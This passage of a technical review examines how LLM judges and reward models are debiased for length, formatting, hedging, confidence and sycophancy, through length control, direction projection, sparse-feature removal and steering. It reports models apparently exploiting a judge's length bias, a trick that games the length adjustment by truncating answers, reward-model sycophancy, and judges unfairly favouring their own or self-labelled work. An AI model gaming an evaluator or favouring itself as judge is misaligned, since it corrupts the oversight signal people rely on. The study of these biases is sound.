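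where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ measures how much length matters. The tanh makes each extra word count for less as the difference grows, and the last term allows for instructions that suit one model better. After the fit, they set the length difference to zero and average the predicted win rates.

The choice of model affects the verdict through the answer's length and through its other properties. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted mediator and estimate the *controlled direct effect*, the effect the choice of model would have if length were fixed.

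Chatbot Arena uses human votes instead of a judge. Its users see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking in 2024:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·style difference).

The style difference covers length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length was by far the most important of these four features. The published ranking uses only the β values, which estimate how the models would compare at equal style. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

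Li and colleagues call length a confounder, although they note that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. "Mediator" is the better word if the question is how the choice of model affects votes, because the Arena picks the models before they write anything. Adjusting the ranking for a mediator removes part of a model's actual effect on votes, rather than a distortion as with a confounder, so somebody has to argue that this part should not count.

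Suppose model A's answers make on average two more useful points than model B's, and each point takes 50 words and raises the log-odds of winning by 0.5. A deservedly wins about 73% of comparisons. Because the length difference predicts the verdicts well, the regression attributes all of A's advantage to length, and the adjusted win rate is 50%. If A had instead added 100 words of padding and the judge favored it just as much, the data would look the same and 50% would be correct.

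Hu and colleagues had people compare GPT-4's answers with the standard AlpacaEval reference answers, and also with new reference answers similar in length to GPT-4's. All figures are win rates in percent.

| GPT-4 instructed to be | Judge, unadjusted | Judge, length-controlled | People, standard reference | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 29.6 |
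| Detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because its figures are far from people's choices against the standard reference. That comparison is unfair, since length control is meant to predict results at equal lengths, which the last column comes closer to measuring. By that measure, the adjusted figure is about right for the detailed answers but 9.5 points too low for those that were also relevant and logical. The regression appears to have attributed some of the real improvement in those answers to length.

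Dubois and colleagues report that adjusting for length raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Open models trained with human-preference methods lost the most from the adjustment, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward length. Extra words may be a better sign of quality when a capable model responds to a request for detail than when a model has been rewarded in training for beating the judge.

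The adjustment also depends on each model's answers varying in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always long, the data can't show how it would do with short ones, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Dubois and colleagues found a related way to exploit the adjustment. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the short length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced it to 12.2%.

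### Why the associations don't settle the causal diagram

Measurements like these can show how strongly a feature tracks quality in a given task, which is the ρ that determined how much removal harmed the evaluator in the earlier examples. They also show that no single value of ρ suits a general evaluator. Nearly every longer answer was better in the legal tasks, while longer answers to questions about research papers were worse. A length direction estimated from both tasks would depend on the proportion of each, and removing it could discard useful evidence in the legal tasks and misleading evidence in the questions about papers.

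The same correlation between length and quality can also fit more than one of the four diagrams for length. Longer legal answers may be better because thorough drafting makes an answer both longer and better, or because extra space lets the writer cover more cases, and the correlation is the same either way. Lamparth and colleagues add that several such mechanisms can link length to quality at once.

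Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which later extended the analysis to emotional tone, includes a similar warning that positive answers may also be better. Li and colleagues propose randomised trials of length and formatting. Randomising length would remove the influence of whatever normally makes some answers longer, but as with the length inversion, the result would still depend on the content of the extra words.

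## Experiments that remove directions from reward models

Fein and colleagues removed length directions from five reward models and compared the verdicts before and after. This comparison can show what a particular model loses without its length direction, which the correlation between length and quality in a set of answers can't. Three of the models come from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and these four scored well on current benchmarks. The fifth dates from 2023 and builds on DeBERTa, a much older language model. Every edit acts on the last hidden state, just before the final weighted sum.

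### Length in school mathematics

For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model write a wrong solution and a correct one, both averaging about 180 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The reward model compared each correct version with the wrong solution. If length makes no difference once correctness is fixed, it should pick the correct solution equally often whether that solution is short or long.

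The table gives this accuracy in percent before and after full-strength projection. Its last column gives the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 0.61 → 0.07 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
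| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.27 → 0.31 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 0.37 → 0.44 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 84% accuracy on long solutions came from length alone. The edit closed the gap between the two versions by bringing both to slightly below chance. This meets the stated target but leaves the evaluator with no useful signal. In a collection where the longer solution is usually right, the unedited model would be the better grader.

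The four newer models instead penalise long answers, after their developers curated the training data to stop them favouring length. AllenAI's model chose the correct solution over the wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56% when it was long. Removing the length direction raised accuracy by 19 points when the correct solution was long and hardly changed it when the correct solution was short.

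On RewardBench 2, however, the same four models give higher scores to longer answers, as in the earlier example with a negative bias. Removing the direction took away the penalty on length, so the correlation between length and score rose slightly in all four, although only the AllenAI model's rise was clearly more than noise.

This test measures only whether the reward model prefers the correct answer. Accuracy on short solutions shows that the newer models lose almost none of their ability to recognise correct mathematics, but the test can't show whether they still recognise useful explanation. The long versions were written to a prompt for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context, which a struggling pupil might well want, so the length direction may include some of that help.

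A single direction also captures length better in some models than in others. In AllenAI's model, a linear classifier separated long from short solutions almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), but after the researchers projected out the direction it used, a new classifier did no better than chance. In the smallest Skywork model, a new classifier still reached an AUC of 0.77 after the same projection.

### Hedged answers

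Fein and colleagues then tested their proposed ranking for hedged answers, which puts unhedged correct answers at the top and unhedged wrong ones at the bottom. Before they removed the hedging direction, hedging a correct answer made the models 9 to 31 points less accurate at ranking it above a wrong one. Afterward, the penalty was within 4 points of zero in every model.

The edited models still distinguished to some extent between questions they could answer and questions they couldn't, though removing tone completely could have left plain and hedged versions tied on both. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the Skywork Llama model originally preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer and 98.6% on questions it got wrong. After the edit, it preferred the plain version 65.4% and 33.7% of the time. Its constant preference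 for plain wording had hidden this sensible difference.

The other models behaved similarly. Across five models and four datasets, on questions the edited models could answer, they gave the plain version the higher score more than half the time in all 20 model-dataset pairs. On questions they couldn't answer, they did so less than half the time in 18 of the 20. One would expect this if earlier layers had already combined tone with correctness and the edit at the last layer left the combined feature in place.

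The edit removed some legitimate signal. On questions they could answer, the four newer models preferred the plain correct version in 85% to 100% of cases before the edit, but in only 56% to 77% afterwards. A model trained against the edited version would be rewarded less consistently for stating correct answers plainly.

Fein and colleagues also looked at 257 comparisons on RewardBench 2 in which the edit changed the preferred answer. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the answers they replaced. This confirms that the direction tracks hedging outside the questions used to find it, but GPT-5.1 did not rate whether the newly preferred answers were better.

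### Confidence labels

In another test, the same kind of edit helped some reward models and damaged others. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer to each question and recorded which version scored highest. They also recorded whether the reward model got the question right, meaning that it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones. A well-calibrated model should score the high label highest on questions it gets right and a lower label highest on questions it gets wrong. The table shows the correlation between the highest-scoring label and whether the model got the question right, after they removed the label directions at different strengths.

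| Reward model | Unedited | Half strength | Full strength | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than 60% in both Llama models, which had the best calibration before removal. Half-strength removal raised the correlation in AllenAI's model and left it unchanged in the Skywork Llama model.

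Fein and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the directions capture in each model. If a reward model simply gives higher scores to high labels, the directions mostly capture that preference, and removing them helps. If its response to the labels already reflects how well it can identify the correct answer, removing the directions also discards that information.

A simple model shows how the strength matters. Write the score gap between the high label and the low label as

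gap = (1 − α)(B + s) + e.

B is a constant preference for high labels, and s is the part of the response along the removed directions that reflects whether the model knows the answer. The rest of the response is e, which may contain more evidence of whether the model knows. If B is large, the high label wins on nearly every question, whatever s and e are, so the correlation is low. Full removal leaves only e, which helps if e contains good evidence, as it seems to in the Qwen models, but hurts if most of the evidence was in s. Removal at half strength keeps some of s while making it easier for e to change the verdict. At a strength of 1.5, the sign of B flips and the low label wins on almost every question, which would explain why the correlation nearly vanishes in the four newer models.

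So no single strength is safe for every evaluator. A developer has to choose one for each reward model, using questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues compared the strengths on their evaluation questions, so the gain at the best strength may be slightly overstated. The labels also appeared only on correct answers, so the table doesn't show how often an edited model would reward a wrong answer that claims high confidence.

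### General accuracy and best-of-N selection

Fein and colleagues checked for wider damage by running the edited models on RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat. Average accuracy was 70.1% before any edit, 69.3% after the length edit, 70.1% after the hedging edit, and 69.3% after the combined edit for length, hedging and answer position.

They call the edits non-inferior, meaning that a statistical test ruled out an average loss of 5 points or more. They chose that margin because it is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so an edit could drop a model several places and still pass. The average also includes the DeBERTa model, which had little accuracy to lose because its 26.4% is close to guessing on a test with mostly four options. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points under the length edit, the largest drop among the newer models.

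Scores on RewardBench 2 also didn't reflect the damage to calibration. When the confidence directions were removed, the Skywork Llama model's score stayed at 89.4%, and the AllenAI model's fell from 79.8% to 79.2%. Most answers in a general benchmark have no explicit confidence label, so a model can lose most of its ability to use such labels without becoming less accurate on the benchmark.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score differences. In one Skywork model, the hedging edit shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. The ranking barely changed, but a developer who used the edited scores as rewards might have to rescale them.

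The best-of-N tests are closer to how developers use reward models. On 807 held-out mathematics problems, each reward model picked one of 64 solutions by a small Llama model. The length edit brought the correlation between score and length among solutions to the same problem close to zero in every model. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models, which are newer, changed by at most 0.2 points. Because correctness is easy to check here, the result is good evidence that the edit did no harm in mathematics.

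Fein and colleagues tested open-ended requests with 512 AlpacaEval prompts. They estimated a new length direction from 293 other prompts by sampling 64 answers to each and contrasting the two longest with the two shortest. The long and short answers were not matched in other respects, so the direction can include any quality that correlates with length. For four of the five reward models, the edited model's choices won 51.5% to 54.4% of length-controlled comparisons with the unedited model's choices. For the fifth, AllenAI's, they won 46.2%, significantly less than half.

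AllenAI's model had gained the most from the matched-pair edit in mathematics, but it lost accuracy on RewardBench 2 and lost this comparison too. The win rates may also understate the harm to open-ended answers. They are adjusted for differences in length, so if an edited model picks shorter answers that leave out something useful, the adjustment may hide part of the loss.

None of these tests trained a model against the edited evaluator.

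### Why sycophancy resisted

Fein and colleagues tried the same approach on sycophancy. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to the question and estimated a direction from the difference between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't. Agreement is harmful if the user suggests a wrong answer and the reward model would otherwise have ranked the right one first, but useful if the user suggests the right answer and the model would otherwise have ranked a wrong one first.

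Averaged over five models and four datasets, removing the direction reduced harmful agreement from 44% to 38% and useful agreement from 51% to 27%. With AllenAI's model on mathematics, harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%, while useful agreement fell from 96% to 28%. On the averages, removing the direction prevents about 6 errors per 100 questions where agreement is harmful and causes about 24 per 100 where it is useful. It would reduce total errors only if questions of the first kind were more than four times as common as those of the second.

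These models represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden state to tell them apart had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, so a projection can hardly remove one without also removing the other.

Hedging was easier because the edit left the model's information about the answer intact, and that information could still affect which wording it scored higher. When a user corrects a reward model, the model by definition lacks that information. The user's suggestion is then its best evidence, and removing the agreement direction discards it.

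### Test sets in which style conflicts with quality

Three other methods from 2026 try to edit reward models more selectively. All three have results on RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse answers written in styles ranging from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. The better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style as the worse answer in Normal pairs, and the plainer style in Hard pairs.

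An evaluator that always chose the plainer answer would get every Hard pair right and every Easy pair wrong. Higher accuracy on Hard pairs can therefore mean either that the evaluator relies less on style or that it has started to penalise style.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes as a baseline an older correction that fits a curve to a reward model's scores as a function of length and subtracts it. With a reward model called FsfairX, this raised accuracy on Hard, where the better answer has the plainer style, from 49.8% to 80.1%. It lowered accuracy on Easy, where the better answer has the fancier style, from 88.4% to 59.6%. The correction therefore reversed the model's accuracy gap instead of closing it. Average accuracy was 71.3% both before and after, so the average alone does not show either change,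 and the Hard figure alone does not show the loss on Easy.

The Normal pairs are the best of the three for detecting lost content, because style doesn't distinguish the two answers. Accuracy on them fell from 75.7% to 74.1%. But even these pairs can't be used to tell whether style was useful evidence. That depends on how often, among the answers the evaluator will grade, the better one is also more elaborately styled, and RM-Bench fixes this proportion by design.

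### Switching off features found by a sparse autoencoder

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) target formatting in *SteerRM*. They wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, and made a copy of each without the formatting. They ran the reward model's activations through sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each resulting feature by dividing its average change between the two versions by how much that change varied across pairs, and selected the ten features with the highest scores. Whenever the reward model grades an answer, their method sets these features to zero and rebuilds the activation from the rest.

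Most of the best candidates were in layers 1 to 3, where a network mainly processes surface details. Some respond to quite specific things, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. Others are less specific. One responds to headings and code blocks, but its automatic description refers to software installation and usage instructions, so removing it could affect more than appearance.

Across six reward models, the edit raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard but lowered it by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. Sun and colleagues reasonably attribute the loss on Easy to the removal of a shortcut, but a shortcut is useful when it usually gives the right answer. On these averages, the edit helps only if style favors the worse answer in more than about 41% of the pairs where style differs.

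The paper describes accuracy on Normal as largely stable, but it fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points in all six models. Formatting bias can't explain that loss, because both answers in a Normal pair have the same style. The removed features may have carried some information about content, or the rebuilt activations may have been slightly inaccurate.

A second experiment shows that gains on the Hard pairs can be misleading. Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in a Skywork model and removed them from the other five models. In one of these, Tulu, accuracy on Hard rose by 28.4 points, the largest gain for their method in the paper, but accuracy fell by 10.4 points on Normal and 37.7 on Easy. Removing the features selected for Tulu itself gave a smaller gain on Hard and did much less harm.

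They also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers without an autoencoder. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% in all six models, and they conclude that debiasing requires sparse features. The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it subtracts the same vector from every activation at several layers, whether or not the answer has any formatting. In two of the six models, accuracy on Easy dropped to about 20% and accuracy on Hard rose to about 81%, which suggests that the repeated subtraction overcorrected and created a strong preference for plain text. Projection removes only as much of the direction as an activation contains, and Fein and colleagues applied it once, at the last layer, with little loss of accuracy.

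Sun and colleagues report results only on fixed test sets, with no model trained against the edited evaluators.

### Fixing a small set of neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edited individual neurons. They measured five features of 500 answer pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They found the neurons whose activations rise or fall most consistently with each feature, and replaced each neuron's activation with its median value. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

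They justify this with the controlled direct effect, which length-controlled AlpacaEval also aims to estimate. They treat the chosen neurons as mediators between the answer and the score, and holding those neurons fixed blocks the effect that passes through them. But they choose neurons by correlation in natural answers. A neuron that responds to completeness would also correlate with length, and fixing it would block a legitimate effect on the score.

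Shinoda and colleagues checked both sides of the usual trade-off between removing bias and keeping legitimate signal. For each feature, they divided RewardBench into pairs where the preferred answer had more of the feature and pairs where it had less. A method that removed too much would do worse on the first group. Neither reward model lost accuracy when the preferred answer was longer, and they conclude that their edit avoids the trade-off.

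But the edit also had very little effect on FsfairX. The model's accuracy was 17.2 points higher when the preferred answer was longer, both before and after the edit. The table compares results on RM-Bench, in percent.

| Reward model and edit | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, length curve subtracted | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 71.2 |
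| GRM, neurons fixed | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 | 68.0 → 68.6 |
| Tulu, its own features removed | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
| Tulu, Skywork's features removed | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 | 66.5 → 60.0 |

Shinoda and colleagues then trained two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on answers chosen by a reward model. For each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst of five answers, and the language models were trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reinforcement learning stage. With the neuron edit, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and trained model. The ordinary win rate rose in three, and the score on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, rose in two.

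Reduced bias may not have caused these gains. FsfairX chose the longer answer about as often after the edit as before (63.4% against 63.2%), yet the models trained with it gained 1.7 and 2.4 points on the length-controlled measure. Differences of that size may come from the training run or from some other effect of the edit.

Stronger corrections had a clearer effect. With GRM and Gemma, a simple length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 61.5%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 57.2% to 50.0% and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.84. The answers were also shorter than Gemma's before this training. The judge's bias toward longer answers could explain part of the decline, but overcorrection would also produce these results.

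### Setting the strength with an accuracy budget

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change the final weights w instead of the hidden state. Their method covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It first trains an encoder with one output for each feature, using text measurements such as word counts and, for most features, rewrites that increase or decrease the feature. It then computes the covariance C between the hidden state and that output over ordinary answers, and edits the weights with

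w′ = w − λ(w·C / C·C) C.

For a single feature, this gives the same scores as projecting C out of the hidden state at strength λ. Since C comes from ordinary answers, it also includes other properties that tend to occur with the feature.

The main safeguard is a limit on accuracy loss. For each feature, the method tries strengths from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than 2 points on 13,172 held-out preference pairs. If no strength qualifies, it leaves the feature alone. This prevents the collapse seen with Tulu, at least on data like the held-out pairs. But the method chooses the largest change within the limit rather than the strength with the highest accuracy, and a 2-point average loss could be concentrated in one kind of task.

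For each new dataset, the method then picks up to four edits by ranking the features on how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It uses no quality labels, so it can't distinguish a feature that biases the scores from one that is legitimately linked to quality.

Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for superficial influences such as an assertive tone. It rose from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena votes. In each of its pairs, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people chose the shorter one.

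On that set, an evaluator that always picks the shorter answer scores 100%, and one that picks at random scores 50%. The average gain of 18 points is about what the reward models would have gained by picking at random. The accuracy budget rules out a change that drastic, but a higher score on Arena-StyleConflict alone doesn't show whether an evaluator has improved, stopped judging content, or begun to penalise length.

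The choice of strengths supports this concern. At λ = 1, the edited scores no longer correlate with the encoder's output for the feature, and higher strengths start to reverse the relationship. With a small Qwen reward model, a single edit gained 4 points on Arena-StyleConflict at λ = 1 and 16 points at the strength the method selected. For that set, the method ranked length first, and the combined edit applied the length edit at λ = 1.5. With another model, GRM-8B, an edit gained 23 points on the Hard pairs at λ = 1 and 9 points at the selected strength. A developer who tuned the strength on Hard pairs would have chosen λ = 1, but the budget appears to have ruled it out because it reduced ordinary accuracy too much.

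Liu and colleagues report results only for the Hard pairs of RM-Bench. Results for the Easy and Normal pairs would have shown whether, and by how much, accuracy fell on other comparisons. Even within the Hard pairs, InternLM2's average accuracy rose by 5.7 points while its accuracy in mathematics fell by 0.9.

The downstream tests are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with reinforcement learning, using the original and edited versions of one reward model based on Mistral 7B. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the trained models' answers to 100 new prompts for correctness, completeness, clarity and calibration, and was told to ignore length and style.

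| Trained model | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 291 |

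The edited reward produced shorter answers without lowering their rated quality, and may have raised it for Qwen. In best-of-N selection with 16, 64 or 256 candidates, the answers chosen by the version with several combined edits were on average 10% to 17% shorter than those chosen by the original, and their quality ratings were 0.01 to 0.23 points higher. The ratings covered completeness, so they could have revealed lost content, but a small loss would not show up in a sample of 100 prompts.

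The Mistral reward model was also a favourable case. Of the five models, it had the lowest initial accuracy on both the Hard pairs and Arena-StyleConflict, so it probably had the most unwarranted reliance on style to remove. A reward model that already penalises length, such as AllenAI's, could respond very differently.

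## Experiments that steer or edit language-model judges

A developer can calculate how an edit at the last hidden state will change a reward model's scores, but not how an edit at an inner layer will change a language-model judge's verdicts. Researchers therefore have to test how the edit affects both good and bad verdicts. They have done this most directly for *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to pick its own answers over those of other models. Some of these picks are correct because the judge's answer is sometimes better, and researchers can use outside judges or answer keys to identify them.

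### Earned and unearned votes

Self-preference bias is the average probability that a judge votes for its own answer, minus the share of comparisons that its answer deserves to win. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split it into two parts:

bias = (1 − A)·U − A·(1 − L).

A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. L measures legitimate self-preference, the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better. U measures unwarranted self-preference, the same probability when its answer is worse. The first term measures how often the judge votes for its own answer when it is worse, and the second measures how often it votes against its own answer when it is better.

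Suppose a judge's answer is better 60% of the time, and the judge votes for itself with probability 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.4 when it isn't. Its unearned credit is 0.16 and its unrecognised merit is 0.06, so its bias is 0.10. An edit could reduce the bias to zero by lowering the first probability from 0.9 to 0.73, without correcting any unearned votes. The edited judge would pass an audit that compared only the number of its self-votes with the number of its deserved wins.

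Even U overstates self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is right, and if it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's answer to the same question, one that also lost to the same rival. They then measured

excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's inferior answer).

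They applied this test to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 39.1%, but this was only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Llama 3.3 70B still showed a larger self-preference on the MMLU exam questions, where its average vote for its own inferior answers was 65.4% and the excess was 23.3 points. On news articles from XSum, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 22.8 points less than those of other models.

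The matching guarantees only that both answers lost to the same rival, so one could still be much worse than the other. The findings still held when Roytburg and colleagues used only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. But for open-ended tasks, they relied on other language models to decide which answer was better.

If most unearned votes come from uncertainty, a direction estimated from them may mostly capture how a judge behaves when it can't tell good answers from bad. Removing that direction wouldn't supply the information needed to tell them apart.

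### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove unwarranted self-preference and measured the damage to correct verdicts. Their team overlaps with Roytburg's. They ran this experiment before the test with stand-in answers, so the votes they counted as unwarranted include ordinary mistakes.

Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 XSum articles, and Llama then judged which summary of each article was better. A majority vote of three other models (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) determined the correct choice. The researchers ran every comparison twice, once with the summaries in each order, and dropped those in which the order changed the result. They sorted the rest into three groups: Llama wrongly chose its own summary, rightly chose its own, or rightly chose GPT-3.5's.

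They corrected the judge by *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to its activations:

h′ = h + αv.

Projection removes more from activations that lie further along a direction, whereas steering moves every activation by the same amount. The researchers built one kind of steering vector from the average difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts. They used gradient descent to find the other kind, which was optimized to make the correct verdict more likely and the biased one less likely. They built both kinds twice, once with prompts that told Llama which summary it had written and once with prompts that didn't.

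For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on the outside judges' verdicts from all three groups, using direct preference optimisation. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed. A good correction reverses many verdicts in the first column and few in the other two.

| Correction | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
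| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unwarranted self-votes, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the justified ones. With the averaged vectors, the judge voted against its own summaries almost regardless of quality. The optimised vector with authorship hidden left about half of the justified self-votes unchanged, but it also reversed half of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many unwarranted votes as the best vectors but did much less harm.

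Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference, and they report reversal rates of 0%, 100% and 88%. A judge with those rates would be wrong nearly every time, which would be difficult without knowing the right answers. The last two figures may therefore be the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same.

They take the damage to correct verdicts as evidence that self-preference has a nonlinear representation or spans several directions. The damage from the averaged vectors may have a simpler explanation. A fixed vector contains no information about the two summaries being compared, so if it pushes the judge towards the rival hard enough to overturn a confident mistake, it will also overturn an equally confident correct vote.

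The outside judges are a weak standard for the cases that matter most, those in which Llama was supposedly wrong to choose its own summary. The researchers checked 283 of the majority verdicts by hand and agreed with only 43.8% of those in which Llama had supposedly made this error, compared with 84.7% of those in which it had rightly chosen its own summary and 90.5% of those in which it had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's. If the researchers always picked one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama's original vote in 56% of the supposed errors. Reversing 97% of these votes without regard to what people thought would lower Llama's agreement with people from 56% to about 44%.

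Even by the outside judges' standard, steering probably made this judge worse overall. The human reviewers agreed with 80.2% of all the verdicts they checked, so unwarranted self-votes must have made up between 11% and 22% of those verdicts. The optimised vector with authorship hidden corrects more verdicts than it spoils only if that share is above about a third, and fine-tuning does so only if it is above about a sixth.

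These results come from one small judge, one rival and one-sentence summaries, so the percentages may not apply to other judges. But the experiment shows that a high correction rate can hide a large loss of correct verdicts.

### Authorship labels as a separate cause

A judge might also favour an answer because the prompt attributes it to the judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated this effect from writing style by using a task with no writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

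Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, and some judges gave higher scores overall. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both differences and excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

They then matched selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels, and described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Actual authorship made no significant difference. Six judges raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised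 scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

The effect also appeared with full research proposals. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Both tasks are subjective, and Chae and colleagues did not test questions with known answers.

Because the selection is identical under both labels, all of the shift is unwarranted reliance on the label. A developer can avoid it by leaving authorship out of the prompt, without editing the activations. *Breaking the Mirror* tested prompts with and without authorship, but a vector derived from prompts that state authorship may combine a response to the label with a response to the summary.

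### Added cues that leave the content unchanged

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven influences on scores: the supposed source of an answer, its length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims about revision, and the author's social identity. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made versions that differed only in one of these. Adding a note that most previous reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 1.56 points on a 1-to-10 scale, while a more emotional tone lowered it by only 0.07.

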